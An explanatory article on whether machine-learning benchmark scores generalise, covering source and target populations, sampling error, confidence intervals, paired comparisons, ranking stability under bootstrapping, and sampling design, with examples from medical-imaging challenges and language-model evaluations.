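# Whether benchmark results generalise beyond the test data to the wider research problem

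## What does a benchmark score estimate?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers, on which researchers compare computer systems that do the same job. A challenge is a benchmark run as a competition, in which organisers collect the cases, teams submit their systems, and a public table lists the results. Both are standard in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn a task from examples. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, needed to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress. It began setting concrete tasks in place of grand promises, with public data for building a system and unseen data for testing it. Medical imaging researchers later adopted the idea widely. *BIAS* (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues,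 2019), a guideline for reporting such challenges, gives a count of 150, with 549 tasks, over twelve years.

A score on a few hundred test cases is useful mainly as evidence about the research problem, which is the general task the benchmark stands for, including all the cases a solution should apply to. Doctors who read about a challenge on detecting a disease, for example, want to know how a system would do on their own patients. How good the evidence is depends on what the score estimates.

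### The parts of a challenge

Suppose the organisers of a challenge want systems to decide whether a scan shows a certain disease. They collect 100 test scans, 80 from scanner A and 20 from scanner B. Each scan is a case, which Maier-Hein and colleagues define as the data for which a system produces one result. Radiologists read the scans in advance, and their verdicts serve as reference labels, the answers that count as correct. Many papers call these labels "ground truth", but Maier-Hein and colleagues avoid the phrase because an expert's verdict only approximates the truth, which nobody knows for certain.

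The organisers also need a metric, a rule that turns the comparison between a system's answer and the reference label into a number. The simplest rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A system's score is then the average over all the test cases:

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the system, *n* the number of cases, *x<sub>i</sub>* the *i*-th scan, *y<sub>i</sub>* its reference label and *m* the metric. One of the systems gets 72 of the 80 scans from scanner A right (90%) and 14 of the 20 from scanner B (70%), so its score on all 100 scans is 86%.

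The average counts every scan equally, so the score is also 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. The system did not score 86% on any scanner in the challenge. The figure depends on the mix of scanners, and if half of the scans had come from scanner B, the same system would have scored 80% with its performance on each scanner unchanged.

The ranking is the order of the systems by score. Organisers usually hand out labelled training cases, and teams have weeks or months to build their systems on them. Some organisers then add a validation phase before the test, with a provisional ranking that teams may use for final tuning.

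### The research problem as a space

Mendrik and Aylward (2021), in *A Framework for Challenge Design*, describe a research problem as a space with three main dimensions: the data, the reference labels and the metrics. Each dimension includes many variables, and any one challenge covers only part of the space. Their example is brain tissue segmentation, in which a system labels every point of a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan as gray matter, white matter or fluid. Scanners and their settings differ between hospitals. Patients differ in age, and older brains more often show shrinkage and lesions. Annotators label differently from one another and from one day to the next, and the software they use also varies. A system may perform well on one combination of these variables and badly on another.

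Mendrik had already run a challenge on this problem, which shows the size of such a patch. Mendrik, Vincken and colleagues (2015) report the limits of their test data in *MRBrainS Challenge*. They tested systems on 15 scans, all from one Philips scanner at one hospital in Utrecht. The people scanned were aged 65 to 80, with a mean age of 71, and lived independently. The organisers chose scans with varying degrees of shrinkage and lesions, and left out those with major artefacts. Research assistants drew the tissue outlines by hand and three experts corrected them. This took so long that the organisers made only one set of labels, so they could not measure how far two annotators would have disagreed.

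The scores therefore apply to one scanner, one age band and one set of labels. The systems may still work elsewhere. Two systems designed for the brains of newborns later did well on these elderly brains, but nobody could have known that from the original table without a further experiment. Mendrik and Aylward call a challenge that explores part of the problem space an insight challenge, and one that represents all of it a deployment challenge.

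### Which cases does the score describe?

The statement "the system is right 86% of the time" has at least three readings.

On the narrowest, it is about the 100 test scans and nothing else. Given the labels and the metric, there is then nothing to estimate, since somebody has counted. (For a language model, which may answer the same question differently on two tries, even this figure carries some uncertainty.)

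On a wider reading, the statement is about the source population, the cases from which the organisers drew the test data. In the example, this might be all the scans the two machines produced in a given year. The 100 scans are a sample, and the score estimates how the system would do on the rest.

Doctors and buyers usually read a benchmark score as an estimate of performance on the target population, the cases they want to draw a conclusion about. These could be scans at a hospital that took no part in the challenge, or next year's scans on a machine not yet installed. Epidemiologists have long distinguished the target population from the source population, which supplies the data. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give the example of a study of gum disease. The source population is patients who attend dental clinics in one healthcare system,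 while the target population is every adult with the disease or at risk of it, including people who never see a dentist. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (2026) reports that researchers commonly speak of "generalising" a finding to the population that supplied the data and "transporting" it to another one.

Maier-Hein and colleagues want the organisers of imaging challenges to describe both the people an algorithm is intended for and the subjects the challenge data come from. In their example, the algorithm is intended for healthy people in Germany who undergo screening, but the data come from healthy white men in Germany who volunteered for a study. Other mismatches are more obvious, such as when a challenge uses data from pigs for an algorithm intended for cancer patients, or includes equal numbers of malignant and benign cases when malignancies are rare in practice.

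Evaluators of language models have begun to make part of the same distinction. NIST, the US standards institute, introduced a technical publication in February 2026 with *New Report*, which distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST's statisticians compared 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because an estimate of generalized accuracy has to account for chance in which questions the benchmark included. The similar questions are those in the benchmark's source population, which may not include a buyer's own questions.

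The source population can also be much narrower than a benchmark's name suggests. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely used benchmarks for recommendation, search and the prediction of links in networks of facts or papers. Seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the population they were drawn from. Recommendation benchmarks, for example, keep only users and items with enough recorded interactions, so they leave out new users and items.

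### The score, the ranking and "the problem is solved"

People also draw different kinds of conclusion from the same table. They may conclude that a system is right on about 86% of such scans, or that it beats another system. One conclusion can generalise when the other doesn't. If every system loses ten points on a harder set of scans, the original scores are too high for that set, but the ranking stays the same.

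A ranking can also change when the systems' results do not. At the workshop that opened the MRBrainS challenge, the team UofL BioImaging came first, one point ahead of the team BIGR2. The organisers then added three free software packages to the comparison, and BIGR2 moved into first place, although neither team's results on the scans had changed. The organisers ranked every system on each tissue under each metric and added up the ranks. The added packages ranked between the two teams on some measures, which changed the teams' totals. The totals came out equal, and BIGR2 won a tie-break on consistency. The order of the top two systems in such a ranking therefore depends partly on which other systems are entered.

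*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings have been benchmarks' main contribution to science, since the order of image classifiers has carried over to new data far better than their accuracy has. It does not extend this argument to benchmarks that merge many language tasks into one ranking.

To say that a problem is solved is a strong claim. It needs a standard of what is good enough, and it only makes sense for the target population. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention MNIST, a benchmark of small images of handwritten digits on which current systems reach about 99.87% accuracy. Researchers regard it as "solved", meaning that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. This does not show that a machine can read any digit a person might scrawl on a form. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that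 generalising from the benchmark to the wider task requires reasons to believe that the learning problem describes the task, that the data represent the kinds of things it involves, and that the metric reflects success at it.

The choice of metric matters because a high average does not show whether a system is fit for use. If one scan in ten shows the disease, a program that calls every scan healthy is right 90% of the time, which beats the 86% in the example, but the program is useless. Maier-Hein and colleagues suggest comparing a system's remaining errors with the disagreement between human annotators. Once the two are about equal, the task can be considered solved. This is a sensible test, but it needs at least two sets of labels, and the MRBrainS organisers had the resources for only one.

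### Three sources of the gap

How far can the score lie from the system's performance on the target population? The difference has three parts:

$$\text{score} - \text{target performance} = \text{sampling error} + \text{adaptivity gap} + \text{distribution gap}$$

Sampling error is the difference between the score and performance on the source population caused by which cases the organisers happened to draw. Another 100 scans from the same two machines might have given 83 or 89 right answers.

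The adaptivity gap is how much a score is inflated when developers use the test data to choose or tune a system. If a team tries many versions and keeps the one that does best on these 100 scans, part of that version's lead comes from a lucky fit to them.

The distribution gap is the difference in a system's performance between the source population and the target population. It would remain even if the organisers tested every case in the source population and nobody had tuned on any of them.

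This split is adapted from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which divides the difference between a system's error on an old test set and its error on a new one built in the same way. There, the adaptivity gap is the entire difference between the error on the old test set and the error on its source population, including chance, and the separate term for chance concerns the new test set. With only one test set, chance and tuning both contribute to the difference between score and source performance. We can separate them by imagining the whole procedure repeated many times, from drawing the cases to choosing the final system. Sampling error averages out to zero over the repetitions, and the adaptivity gap is the average excess that remains.

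Freiesleben and Zezulka list three textbook conditions under which a score is a fair estimate of performance on the source population. The test data must be independent of the system, the cases must be independent draws from a single population, and there must be enough of them. Tuning on the test data violates the first condition and creates an adaptivity gap. Having too few cases makes the sampling error large. If the cases are not independent draws from a single population, it becomes unclear how large the sampling error is or which population the cases represent. A benchmark could meet all three conditions and still have a misleading score for a hospital with different scanners, because none of the conditions concerns the target population.

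The scanner example shows that the distribution gap can make a score too high or too low. Suppose that 90% and 70% are the system's true accuracy rates on the two machines, and that the source population has the same 80:20 mix as the test. Accuracy on the source population is then exactly 86%, the same as the test score, so there is no sampling error or adaptivity gap. At a hospital where half of the scans come from each machine, the system would be right 80% of the time, so the score would be six points too high. At a hospital with only scanner A, it would be right 90% of the time, so the score would be four points too low. Sampling error can also shift the score in either direction, but the adaptivity gap normally makes it too high because it comes from picking whatever scored well.

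These sums are possible only because the test included both machines. Suppose 30% of the target scans come from a scanner C that was not in the test, and the rest come from A and B in the original mix. Li's formula for benchmarks that leave out whole cases weights the kept and excluded parts by their shares. Li applies it to the difference between two systems, but it also works for one, so target performance is 0.7 × 86% plus 0.3 times the unknown rate on scanner C. That gives 60.2% if the system fails on every scan from C and 90.2% if it gets every one right. More scans from A and B would not narrow that range. Narrowing it would take results from C, or an argument for why C should resemble the other two.

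The same scheme covers a change of annotators. Recht and colleagues define a population as a collection of cases together with their labels, so a target hospital whose radiologists use a different threshold for disease is a different population, even if its patients and machines are identical. The scheme takes the metric as given, so it does not cover a change of metric. A score under another metric estimates a different quantity.

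## How far can a score be off by chance alone?

The system in the scanner example got 86 of 100 scans right. The organisers can estimate the likely size of the sampling error in that score from the score itself and the number of scans, without collecting a second set.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Let *p* be the system's accuracy on the whole source population, and suppose that the organisers draw each test scan independently at random. Each scan then adds 1 to the count of right answers with probability *p*, and 0 with probability 1 − *p*. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its own mean, which for a single scan comes to

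$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Variances of independent quantities add up, so the count of right answers over *n* scans has variance *np*(1 − *p*). The score is that count divided by *n*, and dividing a quantity by *n* divides its variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and *p*:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows *p*, so researchers use the observed score in its place to estimate the standard error. For a score of 86% on 100 scans, the standard error is the square root of 0.86 × 0.14 / 100, or about 3.5 points. When *n* is large, the scores from repeated draws roughly follow a normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the mean. This gives a margin of 6.8 points on either side and a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 93%. The 95% describes the procedure,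 so if many organisers each drew 100 scans and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals should contain *p*.

Because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many scans. The margin would be 3.4 points with 400 scans and 0.7 with 10,000. For the same reason, results on part of a test set are much less certain than the overall score. The system got 14 of the 20 scans from scanner B right, and the margin on that 70% is about 20 points. The formula also assumes independent draws, so it underestimates the error when cases come in groups, such as several scans of one patient.

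### Very small test sets

The normal approximation breaks down when there are few cases or when the score is close to 0% or 100%. If a system gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which is more certainty than 20 cases can justify. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a real 20-question test of how well language models use software tools, where some intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%.

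They then measured the problem by simulating thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies, ranging from 0% to 100%, and counting how often the 95% interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, it did so only 92.5% of the time.

The remedy they recommend for simple right-or-wrong scores is either a Bayesian interval or one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's method keeps every value of *p* that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the standard error that belongs to that value of *p*:

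$$|\text{score} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 right answers out of 20, and from 78% to 91% for the 86 scans out of 100. The second interval hardly differs from the simple version.

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested such methods under conditions closer to those of a challenge. They took the results of 19 models on each of 24 medical-imaging tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of results, treated it as the truth and drew thousands of artificial test sets from it. With ten cases, Wilson intervals for accuracy contained the true value close to 95% of the time, but their advantage over other common methods mattered only below about 25 cases. The typical interval for ten cases was still about 50 points wide, which left the true accuracy very uncertain.

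The number of cases needed also depends on the metric. To get an interval 10 points wide, André and colleagues typically needed about 250 cases for classification, where the system gives one verdict per image, but only about 50 for segmentation, where it outlines a structure point by point. This is probably because a verdict is either right or wrong, while an outline gets a graded score based on thousands of points. Averages that weight rare and common diseases equally need more cases. For an interval 5 points wide, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, needed about 1,000 cases, while the average Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two outlines, needed about 250.

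### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Suppose a second system gets 82% on the test, and the margins on the two scores are about 7 points each. These margins aren't enough to judge which system is better, because both systems saw the same scans, and a blurred scan that one gets wrong will often be one the other gets wrong too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating the difference between the two systems on each case and then the standard error of those differences, so that the shared difficulty of the cases cancels out. If the two systems' results vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be on separate sets of cases.

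Right-or-wrong results make the calculation simple. Say both systems are right on 79 scans and both are wrong on 11. Only the first is right on 7, and only the second on 3. The scans on which they agree contribute a difference of zero. Write *b* for the share on which only the first system is right and *c* for the share on which only the second is. The difference in accuracy is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

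$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This comes to 3.1 points, compared with 5.2 if each system had been run on its own set of 100 scans. The first system's lead is therefore 4 points with a margin of about 6, so the two systems could be equally good. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the ten disagreements and leads to the same conclusion. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss, and ten tosses split at least as unevenly as 7 to 3 about 34% of the time.

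How many cases would settle such a question? By convention, researchers call a difference significant if a gap that large would arise less than 5% of the time between equally good systems. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For 80% of test sets to clear that bar, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The true difference, *δ*, must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors. When it is small, this gives

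$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(b+c)}{\delta^2}$$

When two systems are tested on the same cases and exactly one of them is right on 10% of those cases, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 7,800 cases. With separate test sets, two systems scoring 86% and 85% would need about 19,500 cases each. By the same formula, a shared test set of 100 cases is only enough to detect a difference of about 9 points or more, so one system has to win nearly all of the ten or so disagreements.

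| Cases on which exactly one system is right | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 440 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 |

Ranking two systems correctly is easier than showing that the ranking is not due to chance. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures how often small subsets of language-model benchmarks rank two models the same way as the whole benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 random questions ranked models 2 points apart correctly more than 90% of the time. With ten questions, no method of choosing them did better than 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Small subsets are least reliable for similar models, which are the ones people most often want to compare. In a group of models of the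 same size, 25 questions were too few to rank 51% of the pairs reliably.

Even a very large benchmark may not separate models ranked next to each other. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper about a software library for significance tests, reanalysed the published scores of nine language models from 2024 on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. Nine models make 36 possible pairs, and with so many comparisons some will look significant by luck, so Chandrahas used a stricter threshold for significance. A paired test might well have separated more of the neighbours, but it needs each model's answers to each question, and only the total scores were public.

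### The same problems again, or new ones?

The 7-point margin in the scanner example covers how much the score could change with a different set of scans, since an image classifier normally gives the same result each time it sees the same scan. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its score can change from run to run on the same problems, as well as with a different set of problems. Whether the error bar should include variation from the choice of problems depends on what the score is meant to estimate.

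Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. One is the model's average chance of success on the problems in the benchmark. This suits a comparison of two models on a published set of problems, because a repeat would use the same problems. The other is the model's average chance of success on the wider population of tasks that those problems represent. NIST draws much the same distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. A claim about a whole research problem needs at least the wider average.

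Suppose a model solves half the problems in a benchmark every time and never solves the other half. Every run scores exactly 50%, so the score has no chance error as a measure of performance on those problems. But a new draw of problems could easily contain more or fewer that the model can solve. With 100 problems, the standard error for performance on the wider set they were drawn from is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, which is 5 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 10 points.

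Most benchmarks lie somewhere between this case and one in which every problem is a toss-up. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, whose results Ye cites, use a formula that covers the whole range. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the model's chance of solving problem *i*. Let *B* be the variance of these chances between problems, and let *W* be the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), which measures how much the result on a single problem varies from run to run. With *N* problems and *R* runs of each, the variance of the score is

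$$\text{new problems: } \frac{B + W/R}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{same problems: } \frac{W}{NR}$$

More runs shrink only the part that contains *W*. In the half-and-half example *W* is zero and *B* is 1/4, so reruns achieve nothing.

Zhou and colleagues estimated both parts on real data. They gave 16 language models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and ran each model five times on every problem under each of two prompts. A program counted as correct if it passed LeetCode's automatic tests. Applying the usual formula to a model's 495 runs under one prompt, as if they were independent, typically gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the same 99.

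OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, scored 59.6% with the more detailed prompt. Pooling the runs gave an interval 8.6 points wide, but the correct width was 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for the same ones. The pooled interval is too narrow for new problems because five runs on one problem give much less information than one run on each of five problems. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The pooled interval is too wide for the same problems because it counts differences in difficulty as noise, although the hard problems would still be hard on a rerun.

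Error bars for new problems left 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking unresolved. Extra runs could not have helped much, since even an unlimited number would have narrowed the interval for new problems by 14% for the typical model and 23% for the one that varied most. The benefit of extra runs depends on the benchmark and on the model's settings. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and unlimited reruns would remove two-thirds of the variance, narrowing the interval by about 42%. Zhou and colleagues ran their models at a less random setting than is common in tests with many attempts, and a higher setting would probably have produced more run-to-run variation to average out.

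The number of problems still limits how precise an estimate can be. Ye simulated a benchmark of 1,000 problems and estimated a quantity close to the share of problems that a model can ever solve. Even an analyst who knew the model's exact chance of solving each problem would need an interval almost 6 points wide to cover new problems.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the error bars for new problems. They used the most recent public problems instead of drawing them at random from a larger collection, so the interval describes what would happen if these problems had been a random sample of some population. Many benchmarks have the same weakness, which cannot be detected from the formula.

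### How often does the winner change?

Chance affects rankings too, but a ranking alone doesn't show how much. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two invented challenges that produced identical rankings. Each had five systems and 50 test cases. In one, each system beat the next-ranked system on every case. In the other, all the results were drawn from a single distribution, so any difference between systems was luck.

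The bootstrap is a way to imitate new test sets when only one exists. The analyst draws *n* cases at random from the *n* test cases, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then ranks the systems on this new set and repeats the process, usually 1,000 times. If the same system comes first nearly every time, its win does not depend much on which cases the organisers included.

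Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, applied this to real competitions. They asked the organisers of all 14 segmentation challenges held in 2015 for each system's result on each test case, and 13 could supply them. The data covered 124 tasks. They kept the 56 that had at least three systems and were otherwise suitable, and ranked the systems in each task on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

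First place was stable in only 21% of the tasks when teams were ranked by the Dice coefficient, the most common metric. It was stable in 11% under the Hausdorff distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two outlines, and in 9% under a version that ignores the most extreme 5% of mismatches. In the typical task, 15% of the losing teams came first in at least 1% of bootstrap samples. In one task, leaving out a single test case could put any of two-thirds of the losing teams in first place, depending on the case. Challenges of the period typically had about 20 test cases, so this instability is not very surprising.

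These results are from 2015, but the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a 2018 challenge with 19 systems, shows the same dependence on the amount of data. Wiesenfarth and colleagues compared two of its tasks. On the task with many test cases, the winner came first in every bootstrap sample. On the other task, which had ten cases, the winner usually stayed first, but the runner-up often took its place, and the system in fifth place ranged from fourth to thirteenth. Every system came first, sometimes in a tie, in at least 13 of the 1,000 samples. Ties occurred because the ranking method gave systems the same rank when statistical tests could not separate them.

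Bootstrapping ten cases is risky in itself, as Wiesenfarth and colleagues warn. The method can only resample the cases it has, and ten scans may represent the population's variety poorly. If none of them shows an unusually small tumour, none of the 1,000 samples will either.

The bootstrap also leaves the labels and the metric unchanged, and the study of the 2015 challenges showed that changing either can change a ranking. Four tasks had labels from more than one annotator. When Maier-Hein and colleagues ranked the systems separately against each annotator's labels, the rankings differed in 15% of the comparisons under the Dice coefficient and in 62% under the trimmed Hausdorff distance. A system that ranks first in every bootstrap sample could therefore still lose its place if a different radiologist had drawn the outlines. In another task, the system that came last under the ordinary Hausdorff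 distance came first under the trimmed one.

### What researchers report

The calculations in this section take little computing time. André and colleagues found that computing a bootstrap interval takes a few seconds at most for the sample sizes usual in medical imaging. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies that submit AI-based medical devices for approval.

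Research papers often don't report how much their scores could vary by chance. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) reviewed all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, the main conference on medical image computing. Only one reported confidence intervals. More than half gave no measure of variation, while 83% claimed to beat the previous best method.

The published figures in 77 of the papers were enough to reconstruct an approximate interval. The typical interval for the best system was 0.03 wide on the Dice scale, which runs from 0 to 1, and the typical lead over the second system was 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the second system's score fell inside the first one's interval. This comparison is somewhat strict, because both systems normally run on the same cases and a paired test can detect differences that comparing separate intervals may miss.

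*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, covered 347 papers from the same conference, including 126 on classification. It estimated the probability that the first-placed system was not really better than the second-placed one, allowing for the tendency of systems to succeed and fail on the same cases. That probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers had tested whether their differences were statistically significant.

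The raw results were not available, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated from other datasets how often systems agree. The percentages for individual papers are rough as a result, but the overall findings still held when they assumed noticeably more or less agreement.

They also calculated how large the test sets should have been. In the classification papers, the typical gain was 1 point of accuracy and the typical test set had 500 images. Supporting a gain of that size would take at least eight times as many images, or about 4,000. With 4,000 images, a 1-point lead that has already appeared in the results is unlikely to be luck. But if the true difference is 1 point, about half of all test sets will show a smaller lead, so a team that wants a good chance of demonstrating the improvement has to plan for the 7,800 images in the sample-size calculation above.

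## How does the choice of test cases affect what a score shows?

Every margin of error so far assumes that the organisers drew the test cases at random from some population. Most organisers instead take scans that a colleague has already labelled for another study, or pick the cases that seem most instructive. They then average the results as usual, so readers can't tell from the average how the organisers chose the cases.

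### Ways to choose 100 scans

Suppose the archive in the scanner example holds a million scans, 800,000 from scanner A and 200,000 from scanner B. The organisers can label only 100 of them.

Probability sampling means drawing the scans at random, so that every scan in the archive has a known chance of inclusion. The simplest form gives every scan the same chance. The number of scans from scanner B then depends on luck and will usually fall between 12 and 28.

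Stratified sampling removes that element of chance. The organisers divide the archive into groups and draw cases at random from each. If they draw 80 scans from A and 20 from B, the mix always matches the archive. This makes the overall score only slightly more precise. With true accuracies of 90% and 70%, the standard error falls from 3.5 points to 3.4. The bigger benefit is that the organisers can draw extra cases from a small group. With 50 scans from each machine, the margin of error on the result for scanner B shrinks from 20 points to 13. A scan from B is now four times as likely to be included as a scan from A, so the organisers weight the result for A by 0.8 and the result for B by 0.2. The weighted score then estimates accuracy on the whole archive.

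Purposive sampling means choosing cases for what they can reveal. The organisers might ask a radiologist for 50 scans with very small tumours and 50 blurred by patient movement. In convenience sampling, they use whatever is at hand, such as 100 scans that already have labels.

A probability sample lets the organisers estimate a system's score on the whole archive, with a margin of error based on the random selection, without a theory about which scans are hard. The estimate applies only to that archive, so a random sample from one hospital is evidence only about that hospital. A purposive sample shows how systems cope with small tumours and blur, but not how they do on other scans. With a convenience sample, any conclusion beyond the 100 scans needs an argument that the reason they had labels is unrelated to how hard they are. That is often doubtful. For example, a group that labelled scans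 for a treatment study probably threw out the unreadable ones.

### Neyman's case for random selection

Statisticians did not always prefer random selection. In 1926 a commission of the International Statistical Institute described random and purposive selection as two principles, each with its own advantages and defects. "Purposive" then had the narrower meaning of choosing groups of units so that the sample would share the known characteristics of the whole population, rather than choosing cases because they were informative.

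Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, used an Italian example to examine whether random and deliberate selection were equivalent. The statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had to save a sample of about 15% of the family records from the 1921 census before the originals were destroyed. They decided to keep whole districts, 29 out of 214. They calculated that 29 random districts would have only about an 8% chance of matching the country's mean income to within 1.5%, so they chose the districts deliberately. Neyman remarked that the choice of unit seemed to have settled the choice of method in advance. Italy also had 8,354 communes, and randomly selecting the same share of those would have meant more than 1,100 draws, enough for much of the random variation to average out.

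A test set matched to the population on some characteristics can still differ from it on others, just as a sample matched on income can differ on something nobody thought to match. A challenge can have the right mix of ages and sexes and still contain only sharp scans. A random draw balances every characteristic on average, including those nobody has measured.

*Sample survey theory and methods* credits Neyman's paper with laying the foundations of probability sampling. In that paper, Neyman argued for random selection and proposed the term "confidence intervals" for the kind of interval that researchers put around benchmark scores.

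### Challenges for insight and for deployment

Mendrik and Aylward apply this distinction to medical-imaging challenges, drawing on textbooks on research methods in education. Their deployment challenge is meant to show whether a system solves a problem. It needs a large enough random sample, which may be stratified, from the whole population that the problem covers. The labels and the metric must also represent the problem. The training data, test data and hidden hold-out set should all be sampled in the same way. Clinicians help decide what performance would be good enough for use, and the organisers use the hold-out set to test whether any system reaches it.

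An insight challenge is meant to show how and why systems succeed or fail. Its data set can be small and hand-picked, provided that the organisers say how they chose it and analyse more than the ranking. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Mendrik and Aylward, 2018) gives the example of looking for what the methods of the top quarter of systems have in common, then forming a hypothesis about which class of method suits the problem. Further insight challenges can test that hypothesis on other parts of the problem, until researchers know enough to design a deployment challenge.

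By this standard, most imaging challenges have been insight challenges. Mendrik and Aylward argue that the ranking in an insight challenge cannot support quantitative conclusions about the research problem, and they compare calculating statistics from it to running a t-test on a non-random sample. They don't blame the organisers, since collecting a random sample with expert labels takes a lot of money and time, and ethics rules limit which scans can be shared.

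Taken literally, this is stricter than the rest of their paper. They also call the ranking a "rough estimate of relative performance", which is a vague but quantitative conclusion. And they allow tests of practical significance on data that do not represent all patients. These tests assess whether a difference is large enough to affect a decision such as a patient's treatment. It therefore matters how rough the estimate is.

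### What a slight preference for easy cases costs

The question has become more pressing since the internet made very large samples quick and cheap to collect. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. nonprobability sampling*, includes this change in a history of sampling since 1895. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for the error of any sample, random or not.

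Give every case in the population two marks. *R* is 1 if the case is in the test data and 0 if it isn't, and *G* is 1 if the system gets the case right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Let *f* be the share of the population in the test data, which is also the average of *R*. The score is the average of *G* over the included cases, and that equals the average of *R* × *G* over the whole population, divided by *f*. Subtracting the system's true accuracy, the population average of *G*, leaves

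$$\text{score} - \text{accuracy} = \frac{\overline{RG} - \bar{R}\,\bar{G}}{f} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R, G)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is the square root of *f*(1 − *f*), which gives Meng's identity:

$$\text{score} - \text{accuracy} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of *G*, and *ρ* is the correlation, over the whole population, between a case being in the test data and the system getting it right. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the test cases were chosen. It does assume the recorded results are correct, so faulty reference labels are a separate problem.

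Suppose a benchmark contains 10,000 of a million possible questions, and a language model would answer 80% of the million correctly. Then *f* is 0.01, the square root is 9.95 and *σ* is 0.4. With a correlation of 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.4, or 4 points, so the model scores 84%. A random sample of just 100 questions would also have a standard error of 4 points.

A correlation of 0.01 can reflect a noticeable bias in which questions were included. The benchmark contains 8,400 of the 800,000 questions that the model can answer (1.05%) and 1,600 of the 200,000 that it can't (0.80%), so the organisers were about 30% more likely to include a question the model gets right. This could easily happen if they dropped questions whose answers were hard to check. The correlation is small partly because the benchmark contains so few of the questions. Even if the model could answer every question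 in it, the correlation would be only 0.05.

Random sampling keeps the correlation tiny, typically about one divided by the square root of the population size, which here is 0.001. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that probability sampling guarantees this by design. Other selection methods don't guarantee it.

The usual margin of error does not account for bias in how the test cases were chosen. For a score of 84% on 10,000 questions, the 95% interval runs from 83.3% to 84.7%, so it would exclude a true score of 80% on the wider problem. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data make people more confident in a wrong answer. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a poll on the 2024 US presidential election, shows how this error grows with sample size. Measured in ordinary standard errors, it grows with the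 square root of the sample size if the share of the population sampled stays fixed, along with the correlation between being sampled and the value measured.

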